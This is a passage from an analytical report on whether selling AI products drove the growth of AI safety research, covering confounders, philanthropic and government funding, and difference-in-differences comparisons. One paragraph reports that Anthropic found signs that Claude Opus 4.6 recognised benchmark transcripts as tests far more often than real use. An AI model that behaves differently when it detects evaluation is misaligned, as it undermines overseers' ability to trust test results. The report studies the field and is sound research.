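Publication delay distorts the comparison most if it differs between the groups. Labs can post a result on their own websites as soon as it is ready, while many university papers wait for a conference. Suppose both groups' research grows by 36% a year before 2022 and by 149% a year afterwards, as safety papers at the three conferences did, but university papers come out six months later than lab papers. The delay makes the labs look 17% further ahead than they are in the slow period and 58% further ahead in the fast period. Difference-in-differences would then wrongly attribute to products a 35% increase in the labs' output relative to the universities'.

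### Larger models as a common cause

AI developers have made their models more capable largely by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling is a confounder in the strict sense because it can lead to both new products and new safety research. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 before it had anything to sell, and the model's size made it worth paying for. Even if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 as a research project, its safety staff would still have had new failures to write about.

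For later models, scaling is partly a mediator, because investors who expected sales helped pay for the computing power. An analyst who controls for the capability of each lab's latest model removes the confounding, but also removes the part of the effect of selling products that comes through scaling. Without that control, the estimate includes both. An analyst could run the calculation both ways, and the true effect should lie between the two estimates if more capable models lead to more safety research and nothing else is wrong with the comparison.

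More capable models changed what researchers worked on in a way that press coverage alone could not have. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) describes an "existential crisis" among natural language processing researchers after the success of ChatGPT and similar systems. AI safety had many open problems for researchers who needed new ones because a model had just solved theirs.

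The timing suggests that public attention mattered as well as capability. OpenAI had described InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, earlier in 2022, so much of the ability existed before ChatGPT's launch made people notice it. Capability and attention were then acting together, and it is probably impossible to tell how many researchers each influenced.

### What the conference papers are about

The subjects of safety papers are more informative than their number. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the source of the yearly conference counts, assigned each of its 2,328 safety papers to one subject. The last column below is a rough judgement about the research and is not part of that classification.

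| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share | Does it need a highly capable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | Often not |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% | Sometimes |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 13% | Often not |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 286 | 12% | Sometimes |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% | Sometimes |
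| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% | Sometimes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% | Yes |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% | Usually |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% | Sometimes |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% | Usually |
| Seven other subjects | 80 | 3% | Varies |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, and scheming and deception grew from almost nothing. We would expect this change if more capable models had driven it. Testing whether a 2019 model could help someone build a weapon would not have been worthwhile, however much publicity there was.

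These new subjects account for only 142 papers, or 6% of the total. Even if more capable models caused all 142, those papers would explain little of the overall growth. More capable models must have had most of their effect on older subjects, as when researchers switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots.

The growth of interpretability research is weaker evidence for the scaling explanation than it first appears, because researchers can do much of this work on small models. The growth also began well before ChatGPT. The search behind *A genealogy of AI safety* found 34 interpretability preprints from 2020 and 69 from 2021. The number rose to only 81 in 2022, then reached 657 in 2025.

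Silva found the opposite trend. Interpretability fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while a combined category of robustness, defence, control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 shares come from only 34 papers, about 19 on interpretability and 6 in the combined category. The other classification also had very few early papers, so neither is good evidence of what the field worked on in 2020.

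The two sources agree more about recent years than they seem to. The table lists adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards and control as four separate subjects, but together they have 792 papers, more than interpretability's 657. Interpretability is the largest subject in the table partly because the classification splits up research on attacks and defences. The claim that the field moved from robustness to interpretability therefore depends on the categories, but tests for dangerous capabilities arrived late however the papers are grouped.

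### What outsiders could study

Scaling would have affected labs and universities equally if both had been able to study the same models. Open-weight models narrow this gap in access. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, alter it and examine its internals. Google's BERT, from 2018, was an early example, and Meta later gave outsiders access to the much more capable LLaMA. Access to internals matters for interpretability because a customer who uses a closed model through an API usually sees only the text it produces. In July 2024, DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a public set of tools for finding concepts inside its open Gemma models.

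Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones in 2026, and the gap rules out some research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed later that month. Both models are closed, so a researcher who had only open-weight models at that point could not have studied a model with this ability.

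Other research requires access to both a closed model's internals and records of how people use it. In May 2026, Anthropic described a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. When it applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, it found signs that the model had identified the exchange as a test in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1% of real use. Outside researchers could try the method on an open model, but they could not have made this comparison for Claude.

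The difference in access varies by subject, which makes a test possible. A university can study interpretability on an open model almost as well as a lab can, at least for basic questions. For research on the most advanced abilities, the lab has a head start that may last until a comparable open model appears or the lab sells access to its own.

### A test by topic

The rival explanations predict different patterns of growth, so the test compares growth in safety topics that need frontier models with growth in topics that don't, both inside and outside the labs.

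| Explanation | Topics that need frontier models | Other safety topics |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Grow at similar rates inside and outside the labs | Same |
| More capable models | Grow first inside the labs, then outside | Change little |
| Revenue from products | Grow faster inside the labs | Also grow faster inside the labs |
| Customer demand | Grow faster inside the labs if customers benefit | Same |
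| Secrecy about products | Grow more slowly inside the labs | Little difference |

In an invented example, the number of papers on frontier topics grows ninefold at the labs and sixfold elsewhere, so the labs' growth factor is 1.5 times as large. Papers on other topics double in both places, which makes that ratio 1. Public attention and revenue that a lab spreads over all its safety teams can't easily explain the difference, because either should have helped both sets of topics. Something specific to the labs' work on frontier models must be responsible, most likely early access to the models or customer demand.

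If papers on other topics had instead tripled at the labs and doubled elsewhere, the ratio would have been 1.5 for both sets. That would suggest that something lifted all the labs' safety research, such as revenue. Econometricians often divide one ratio by the other, or subtract their logarithms, and call the result a *triple difference*. Here it would be 1, or no effect. Anyone who reported only that number would miss the labs' 50% gain relative to everyone else across all topics.

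Early access to more capable models and customer demand both lead labs to do more research on frontier topics. An advantage that comes from early access should shrink once open-weight models are as capable as the labs' own, whereas one that comes from customer demand should last. The advantage from customer demand should also be larger for defences against misuse, which customers want, than for research on whether models scheme.

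Existing counts allow a crude version of the test. In the study by Delaney and colleagues, safety evaluations, power-seeking and model organisms made up 13 of the labs' 80 papers, or 16%. At the conferences, the closest subjects (tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, and model organisms) made up 94 of 2,328 papers, or 4%. The labs' share is four times as large, which fits the idea that access matters. But enhancing human feedback, the most commercially useful category, made up 39% of the labs' papers, compared with 20% for alignment training at the conferences, which fits customer demand as an explanation. Interpretability, which outsiders can study on open models, made up similar shares, 24% at the labs and 28% at the conferences.

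These figures describe the mix of topics but not how it changed, so they can't show how selling products affected research. The two studies also use different categories and cover different years, and only 13 lab papers are on frontier topics, so reclassifying a few would change the comparison.

A proper test would need a single classification of labs and outsiders that starts before 2020. It would also have to account for topics that change category, since an experiment that needed the best closed model in 2023 may run on an open one in 2026. Recording which model each paper studied, and whether outsiders could obtain it at the time, would be more reliable than sorting papers by subject. Most papers name the models they use, so the information is already available.

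## New philanthropic and government money as a rival explanation

Philanthropists and governments pay for much of the safety research done outside the labs, and they have spent far more on it since 2022. If they increased their spending for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT or Claude, their money could explain some growth in safety papers that would otherwise look like an effect of selling products.

Philanthropic money could even explain some of the growth inside the labs. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that prepared software engineers for careers in safety. The project became MATS, which now trains several groups of around 100 people a year. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), former participants make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies.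 When a lab hires them and publishes more, philanthropy has paid for part of the increase by funding their training.

Outside money can also reduce the labs' output. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that many people, especially staff at frontier labs, could do more good by starting their own projects, and offers to fund them. When a lab researcher accepts, their future papers no longer count toward the lab's total.

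### The collapse of FTX

The period began with a loss of funding. In February 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a philanthropic arm, the Future Fund. It planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the fund spent about $32 million on AI safety between February and August, and would have spent about $64 million in a full year at that rate. Open Philanthropy, probably the largest safety funder at the time, spent about $46 million in 2023.

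The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later. According to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), some researchers at top universities never received money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

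FTX's collapse is useful evidence because philanthropic money fell while public attention rose. The number of safety preprints more than doubled in 2023, which should have been a poor year if philanthropic money was the main influence on safety research. Whatever caused the growth outweighed the loss of FTX's money.

The fund's collapse is an imperfect test of this explanation, because grants it paid in the summer of 2022 would still have supported research in 2023, and other funders may have taken over some of the abandoned projects. Still, it is hard to see how new philanthropy could have started the boom when one of the field's largest funders had just disappeared. The loss also fell on universities and nonprofits, which depend on grants, so a comparison that starts in late 2022 may make the labs look slightly better than they should.

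### Philanthropic money since 2023

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder, but how fast its funding grew depends on which of its totals one uses. Its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up the organizations they work for) grew 2.1-fold, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Its technical safety grants, which the CEO's letter totals separately, grew 3.4-fold, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

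Outsiders also arrive at different totals. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* used public grant databases to estimate Open Philanthropy's safety grants at $63.6 million in 2024. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the main funders, adds up two public lists of grants to get $409 million for 2025. Comparing the first source's 2024 figure with the second's 2025 figure would make funding appear to grow more than sixfold in a year.

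The overview puts funding from all funders at $111.2 million for 2024. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent about $32 million a year on their own safety teams (range $19 million to $54 million). That estimate multiplies staff numbers by typical salaries and doubles the result to cover other costs, so it probably misses much of what the labs spend on computing power. Still, outside funding was clearly large enough to affect the field.

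Some of the apparent growth comes from counting the same donor twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which the investor Jaan Tallinn gives, distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, and expects to reach $64 million in 2026. Manifund reports that Tallinn is providing $34 million of the 2026 main round, about as much as the fund's 2025 total. Nearly all of the expected increase in 2026 comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who was already one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors.

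Smaller funders overlap in the same way. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes four new grant programmes that together committed $8.5–9.7 million in one year, but it was unclear how much of that money was additional.

### Government programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. The programme was a partnership with Open Philanthropy and another philanthropic organization, Good Ventures, so its planning probably began before the release. NSF (2023) announced $10.9 million of investment around the beginning of November. The programme's budget was $20 million over two years, including a $5 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Adding the programme's budget to Open Philanthropy's grants would count that $5 million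 twice.

Britain offered a much larger sum, but counting all of it as safety funding would be a serious overcount. On 24 April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* promised research on safety and reliability, but also promised to spread the technology through the economy and build national capability. The government planned to invest the money in infrastructure and in buying AI for public services.

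The AI Security Institute's budget is now flat. The government department responsible for it planned £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). This can support steady research, but it can't explain further growth. The institute also reports more than £15 million in grants to others.

The UK's AI Security Institute announced its best-known grant programme, the Alignment Project, in summer 2025. By February 2026 it had over £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) promised a second round that summer. But the institute later announced on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed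 and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

The newest American programme, AI Forge, brings together the NSF, DARPA (the military research agency) and CAISI (the government's centre for AI standards). It will pay universities to study interpretability, control and robustness. In its June request for ideas from universities, DARPA (2026) proposed $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year. Abstracts for the second cycle of grants were due on 6 November 2026, so those grants can't have affected any of the paper counts discussed so far. The labs have some influence on the programme's direction, since its research challenges drew partly on a workshop with eight frontier AI companies (DARPA, 2026).

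### Money committed, paid and expected

The large totals for 2026 are mostly commitments or plans. Coefficient Giving renewed its funding for the research group Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, and granted Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, more than $70 million over two. Together, the two grants add about $138 million to the 2026 commitments but pay for about $58 million of work a year. Coefficient's commitments may therefore have grown much faster than its grantees' annual spending.

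The gap is even wider at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund cites a September 2026 report that the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, including medical research, had approved agreements worth over $750 million, and had paid out nearly $200 million. By 1 November, it had still not published a list of its grants on AI resilience, the programme that includes model safety.

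Here are five of the digest's estimates for 2026, with the basis for each.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; over $130M in grants awaited completion in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page that Longview later removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, which also covers other causes |
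| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Plan; Astralis had raised over $60M by August |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Recommended grants |

Expectations about AI safety funding have often been wrong. The Future Fund's plan for up to $1 billion is the extreme case, but the Navigation Fund also announced $20 million a year for AI safety that seems never to have materialized. One reader of the funding overview predicted that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, would give $30 million in 2024, and the overview later estimated $5 million. Expectations can also be too low. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on track for nearly three times the 2025 total.

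Public databases don't solve the problem, because funders enter grants late. In autumn 2026, Coefficient's two main lists showed about $287 million for the year so far, less than it had committed in August alone. An analyst measuring 2026 funding from those lists would need to wait a year or more for them to be complete.

### Whether the money came early enough

Money committed in 2026 can't explain papers published in 2024. Even a grant made early in 2024 would have come too late for most of that year's conference papers.

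The NSF's programme shows how long grants take to produce papers. The first proposals were due on 26 May 2023, and the NSF announced its investment about five months later. A professor who used the money to hire a student in early 2024 and finished a first study within a year would have presented it at a conference in 2025. The second round of proposals was due in January 2024, so papers from that round would have come later.

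Nonprofits can move faster, but they also need time to hire. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a research nonprofit that planned in January 2026 to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year, using money committed during 2025. Most papers by the new staff should appear in late 2026 or later.

The growth in safety preprints mostly came before the growth in money.

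| Year | Safety preprints | Growth in preprints | Coefficient Giving's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 427 | 22% | |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% | |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% | $168M |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% | $351M |
| 2026 | | | Over $1B expected |

Preprints grew fastest in 2024, a year before Coefficient's commitments doubled. There is no published 2023 figure for its broad total, but the funding overview puts Open Philanthropy's safety grants at $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, an increase of 38%. That increase is unlikely to have caused preprints to grow by 146% in the same year.

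Older grants could have contributed to the growth. Coefficient has funded AI safety since 2015, and some of the people it supported early on were ready to supervise others when interest surged. But steady funding over many years doesn't explain a sudden acceleration well, unless something else made the earlier grants produce results all at once.

Grants can affect research before anyone receives them. Professors who hope to win a grant may start a pilot study when they read the call for proposals, and those who fail may publish the study anyway. Coefficient's large call for technical safety research, published in early 2025, could therefore have increased output that year by more than the number of grants suggests. This shortens the delay between funding and publication by some months, but the call still can't explain papers from 2023 or 2024.

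The search of conference papers for links to the established safety world also suggests that specialist funders played a limited role. Even if philanthropists had paid for every 2026 safety paper with such a link, they would have directly funded only about one in six of that year's safety papers. General government grants may have supported many of the others, but those grants existed before 2022 and researchers could have spent them on other subjects, so the grants would not explain why they chose safety.

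New money is therefore a weak explanation for the first two years of the boom, but a plausible one for some of the later growth. It will be a serious rival explanation in any study that extends to 2027, when much of the money committed in 2026 should begin to produce papers.

### Money that the labs' products brought in

Some of this money exists only because the labs had something to sell, which makes it a mediator between their products and safety research.

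The labs' direct grants are the easiest to trace. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. It distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025 and now seems to be winding the fund down. In December 2023 OpenAI announced another $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for outside research on controlling very capable AI. The funding overview attributes $3 million of its 2024 total to the AI Safety Fund and $9.9 million to the Fast Grants, so together they supplied about 12% of the money that year.

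OpenAI also gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its budget. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the amount as $7.5 million and argues that no single organization can make advanced AI safe. The AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as backers, but without amounts. Nvidia, whose chips the labs use to train their models, promised computing power valued at $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain, which a count of cash grants would miss.

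The OpenAI Foundation could become much more important than any of these. Its stake in OpenAI is valuable because investors expect the company to earn money from products, so the foundation's grants depend on commercialization even though it is a nonprofit. If it gives $250 million to AI safety in 2026, it will provide about 13% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from all the funders in its main table. That total includes some double counting, and the foundation's figure is among the least certain.

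Donors who own shares in the labs may be the next source of funding. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects the AI boom to produce a surge of philanthropy, and the organization is expanding partly to prepare for it. Anthropic's shareholders are obvious candidates, because successful products make their shares more valuable. But Coefficient doesn't identify the expected donors or say how much they might give, so nobody can estimate their contribution yet.

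Astralis, by contrast, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It raises funds from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates its funding. When Coefficient invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its AI policy work doesn't depend on the company's value.

Refusing lab money protects a funder's independence, but the labs' products can still be the reason it receives money from others. A donor who made a fortune in property might give to Astralis because ChatGPT alarmed them. The British taskforce used public money, but its announcement cited ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of the technology it was responding to. To decide whether money is a mediator, an analyst has to know both where it came from and why the funder gave it.

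Coefficient Giving's own explanation involves both products and model capability. The head of its AI safety grantmaking now thinks transformative AI may arrive sooner, largely because of better models, the rise of AI that writes software, the labs' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI. Revenue growth is plainly a result of products, and people use AI mostly through products. But better models might have worried Coefficient even if the labs had never sold access to them. Capability is then the underlying confounder, and it increases safety research partly through funding. The CEO's letter also attributes the growth in technical safety grants partly to better models, which had made safety experiments more practical.

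### What adjusting for the money does

An invented example shows how much the origin of the money matters. Researchers outside the labs publish 100 safety papers a year before the labs have products and 300 a year afterwards. Of the 200 additional papers, 50 come from the general growth of AI research, 90 from new grants and 60 from other consequences of the products, such as access to the models. If $s$ is the fraction of new grants that funders made because of the products, then

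$$\text{effect of products} = 60 + 90s.$$

An analyst who adjusts for funding tries to compare the two periods as if researchers had received the same amount of grant money in both. If each additional $1 million in grants produces three papers and grants rose by $30 million, the adjustment removes 90 papers and leaves 60, whatever the value of $s$.

That is correct only if $s$ is zero, meaning that funders would have made all the new grants anyway. If products caused every new grant, the true effect is 150 papers and the adjustment removes 60% of it. Without the adjustment, the estimate is 90 papers too high when $s$ is zero, because it includes papers that philanthropy would have funded regardless.

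The share of money that came directly from companies is a rough lower bound for $s$. If $s$ were 12%, as in the overview's figures for 2024, the effect would be about 71 papers. The true fraction is probably higher, because company grants were new and so made up more of the increase in funding than of the total, and because some other funders were also reacting to products. But we can't tell from the published totals whether the effect was 80 papers or 140.

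The example concerns research outside the labs, where nearly all of these grants go. Grants that funders made because of the products would be a spillover in a comparison between labs and universities.

A sensible compromise is to adjust only for funding that had little to do with the labs' products. The Future Fund's grants and their sudden end qualify, because FTX failed for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Tallinn's giving through SFF also looks fairly independent, since it has barely grown. Coefficient Giving's additional hundreds of millions are much harder to classify, because its decision-makers were responding to both better models and rising sales.

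## Whether universities, nonprofits and non-commercial labs can serve as comparison groups

According to the fourth view, nobody can separate the effect of products from everything else. The best argument for it is that commercial labs have changed every group of researchers an analyst might compare them with. If ChatGPT led hundreds of academics to take up safety research, analysts can't use those academics' output to estimate what OpenAI would have published without ChatGPT.

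A comparison group has to resemble the labs closely enough that its output would have grown at about the same rate as theirs if they had not sold products. It also has to be unaffected by those products. These requirements conflict because the outsiders who most resemble lab researchers also write papers with them, move in and out of jobs at the labs and run experiments on the labs' models. Mathematicians who have never used a chatbot are largely unaffected by the products, but there is no reason to expect their output to grow at the same rate as OpenAI's.

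The career of Nathan Lambert, until recently a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows how a commercial product can influence nonprofit research. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he recalls wasting his time at the company Hugging Face until ChatGPT came out. He then wrote a popular post about RLHF, formed a team at Hugging Face and moved to Ai2 in October 2023. There he made what he describes as the first test for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. An analyst who used Ai2 as a comparison group would subtract this work from the labs' growth, wrongly treating it as unrelated to OpenAI's product.

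Some researchers work for both a company and a university. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts Microsoft among its companies and the University of Washington among its universities. In March 2026, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that Farhadi and two colleagues, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, were joining Microsoft and keeping their professorships at that university. A safety paper by any of them could therefore be counted as company or university research.

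This problem is worse for some groups than for others. For each group, an analyst needs to know whether it published before 2020, whether its output rose and fell with the labs' output in those years, whether later shocks affected it as much as they affected the labs, and how much the labs influenced it.

### How the labs affect other researchers

Joint authorship is the easiest influence to count. Among the conference safety papers described earlier, 107 have an author from Google DeepMind, 74 have one from OpenAI and 51 have one from Anthropic. But DeepMind researchers led only 42 of the 107. An analyst who credits each paper to the organization that led it would assign the remaining 65 to other organizations.

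Joint authorship is a small problem for universities as a whole. The three labs appear on at most 232 of about 2,300 papers, or about a tenth. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies they studied and universities. An analyst could leave the joint papers out of the universities' total.

Supervision is harder to remove because the author list may not show it. Lab researchers often mentor papers that outsiders lead. MATS, the training programme that Open Philanthropy helped to start, leads the conference count with 48 papers, partly because a fellowship programme's total includes papers that mention it only in the acknowledgements. If a MATS fellow writes a paper with advice from someone at Anthropic, the paper will look like nonprofit work.

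Academics also constantly leave for the companies and come back, according to Strauss and colleagues. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in 2021. When a researcher leaves the comparison group, the group may not lose as many papers as that person would have written, because someone else may take over the role. Lambert attributes much of his own rise to many senior scientists joining companies that publish little, just as interest in the field surged.

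The labs' models probably affect more outside papers than any of these personal ties, because a researcher can study ChatGPT without any contact with OpenAI. The labs' grants also influence outside research.

But working with a company can also hold outside research back. According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partners usually get very limited access and need the company's approval to publish. A lab that becomes more secretive could therefore reduce a university's output along with its own.

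### What spillovers do to the estimate

Suppose that without products, the labs and the comparison group would both have added $g$ papers a year. Products add $\tau_L$ papers at the labs and $\tau_C$ in the comparison group. Difference-in-differences then gives

$$(g + \tau_L) - (g + \tau_C) = \tau_L - \tau_C.$$

The estimate equals the effect on the labs minus the effect on the comparison group. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) proves that this holds regardless of how spillovers occur, provided that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the treatment and didn't anticipate it. Spillovers could therefore still bias the estimate even if the two groups' trends were perfectly parallel before 2020.

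In proportions, the general growth cancels in the same way. If both groups would have grown by a factor of $G$, and products raise their output by the fractions $p_L$ and $p_C$, the estimated ratio is

$$\frac{G(1+p_L)}{G(1+p_C)} = \frac{1+p_L}{1+p_C}.$$

If products raised the labs' output by 30% and the universities' by 20%, the ratio is 1.30/1.20, or about 1.08, so a real gain of 30% looks like a gain of 8%. Very different changes in the two groups could also produce an estimate of 8%.

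| Effect of products on the labs | Effect of products on universities | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +8% | None | +8% |
| +30% | +20% | +8% |
| +117% | +100% | +8% |
| −10% | −17% | +8% |

In the last row, products reduced safety research everywhere, but the labs suffered less than the universities and so appear to have benefited.

Mealli and Viviens raise the same possibility about Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage. In 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. Card and Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with restaurants in neighbouring eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum didn't change. Average employment per restaurant, in full-time equivalents, rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. The estimated effect was 2.75 extra workers per restaurant, of which 2.16 came from the fall in Pennsylvania.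 But some Pennsylvanians may have crossed the border for the higher wage, leaving restaurants at home short of staff. If so, the policy caused part of Pennsylvania's fall, and the estimate overstates how much employment rose in New Jersey because of the policy.

When a lab hires from its comparison group, the comparison overstates the lab's increase in the same way, and the error is larger when the group is smaller. Suppose a lab publishes 20 safety papers a year and hires researchers who write four more, so its output rises by 20%. If they come from universities that together publish 500 papers, the universities' output falls to 496 and the lab's estimated increase relative to them is 21%, close to the actual 20%. If they come from a nonprofit that also publishes 20 papers, the nonprofit's output falls to 16 and the estimate is 50%.

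Here are the main channels and the direction in which each one pushes the estimate.

| Channel | Comparison group's output | Estimated effect on the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the labs' models | Rises | Too low |
| Interest in AI that the labs' products created | Rises | Too low |
| Grants, supervision and joint papers | Rises | Too low |
| Researchers leaving the labs for the group | Rises | Too low |
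| Labs hiring the group's researchers | Falls | Too high |
| Competition that makes computing power and staff dearer | Falls | Too high |
| Company control over what partners publish | Falls or comes later | Too high |

*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) states that a spillover onto the comparison group biases the estimate in the opposite direction. A positive spillover makes the estimate too low, which hides a gain or exaggerates a loss, and a negative spillover does the reverse.

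### University groups

Universities have by far the longest record of safety research outside the labs. The headcounts discussed earlier include nine university organizations and researchers with starting dates before 2021, among them the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. They leave out many more academics who did safety research outside such groups.

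Even institutions with a long history may have published too few papers to measure an earlier trend. The three machine learning conferences accepted only 66 safety papers from institutions worldwide from 2019 to 2021. The comparison by Strauss and colleagues has many more papers because it covers all generative AI, but it begins in January 2020, only five months before OpenAI opened its API. Nobody has shown that safety research at universities and at the labs grew together before the labs sold anything.

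The later shocks also affected the two groups unequally, since the labs had new models first and more academics changed subjects. Comparing only research that both groups could have done on the same models largely removes the difference in access, but not the effect of academics changing subjects.

An analyst can also overstate academic growth by choosing universities for their current success. Suppose someone lists the leading academic safety groups of 2025 and traces their output back to 2019. The list will include groups that started small and grew quickly but omit those that gave up safety research, which makes the labs look worse by comparison. It would be better to start with everyone who published safety research by 2019 and follow them forward, including those who stopped.

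Some of those people will have moved to the labs. Counting them under their 2019 employer keeps their moves from inflating the estimate, but it also counts research done at OpenAI as university research. Dropping them avoids that problem but may remove the most productive academics. An analyst should probably calculate the estimate both ways and report the difference.

Butts suggests another way to limit spillovers: comparing the affected group with units too far away for the treatment to reach. His example is Empowerment Zones, poor US districts where the government gave businesses incentives to locate. One study compared the zones with districts whose applications had failed, most of them far away, and found a significant reduction in poverty. Another compared them with districts within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. The policy may have worked but also helped the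 zones' immediate neighbours, in which case the second study's comparison would have subtracted most of the benefit.

For safety research, a comparison group might count as distant from the labs if it has no lab co-authors, no lab funding and no experiments on the labs' models. Lambert reports meeting many graduate students at a leading university who were building on Olmo, Ai2's open language models. These students depend much less on the labs' products than students who study ChatGPT do.

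Distant groups are also less like the labs, which weakens the comparison. Academics who work on theory or small open models may be in a subject that is growing more slowly. Butts acknowledges that his approach fails when a shock affects everyone, even distant groups. Removing papers about ChatGPT would still leave papers by people who entered the field because they had used it.

### Safety nonprofits

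Most safety nonprofits are too young to serve as a comparison group. The headcounts list 70 technical organizations and research groups, of which only 16 are listed as starting before 2021. Two of those are OpenAI and DeepMind, and nine are the university groups and researchers mentioned above. Of the other five, GoodAI is a company, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Truthful AI, CORAL and EleutherAI are nonprofits with an estimated 20 staff between them.

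Even these four don't provide a continuous record. In the headcounts, MIRI's technical work ends in 2024, when MIRI turned to advocacy, and that removes half of the 20 people. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the nine university groups, closed the same year. If an analyst keeps both in the comparison group, these losses lower the group's growth and make the labs look better. Leaving them out limits the group to organizations whose research continued, which biases the comparison toward survivors.

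The best-known safety nonprofits started in 2021 or later. Redwood Research dates from 2021, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI from 2022, and the evaluation organizations METR and Apollo Research from 2023. Because they grew from nothing, they can't show what an established lab would have done without selling products. They could be compared with Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, but both sides would be hiring their first researchers in the "before" period.

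The newer nonprofits also depend heavily on the labs. For those that evaluate frontier models, much of their work would have been impossible if the labs had kept their models private, so more of their papers result from commercialization than at a typical university. Nonprofits that work on theory depend less on the labs, but there are too few of them to form a comparison group, and their research is the least similar to the labs'.

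### Non-commercial AI labs

Ai2 is the most promising candidate among the non-commercial labs. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the nonprofit in 2014, so it had years to publish before the API. It employed roughly 200 people in March 2026, according to GeekWire, and it trains its own language models, so it resembles a frontier lab more than a university department does. However, its models are much smaller than a frontier lab's, and it works on many subjects besides safety.

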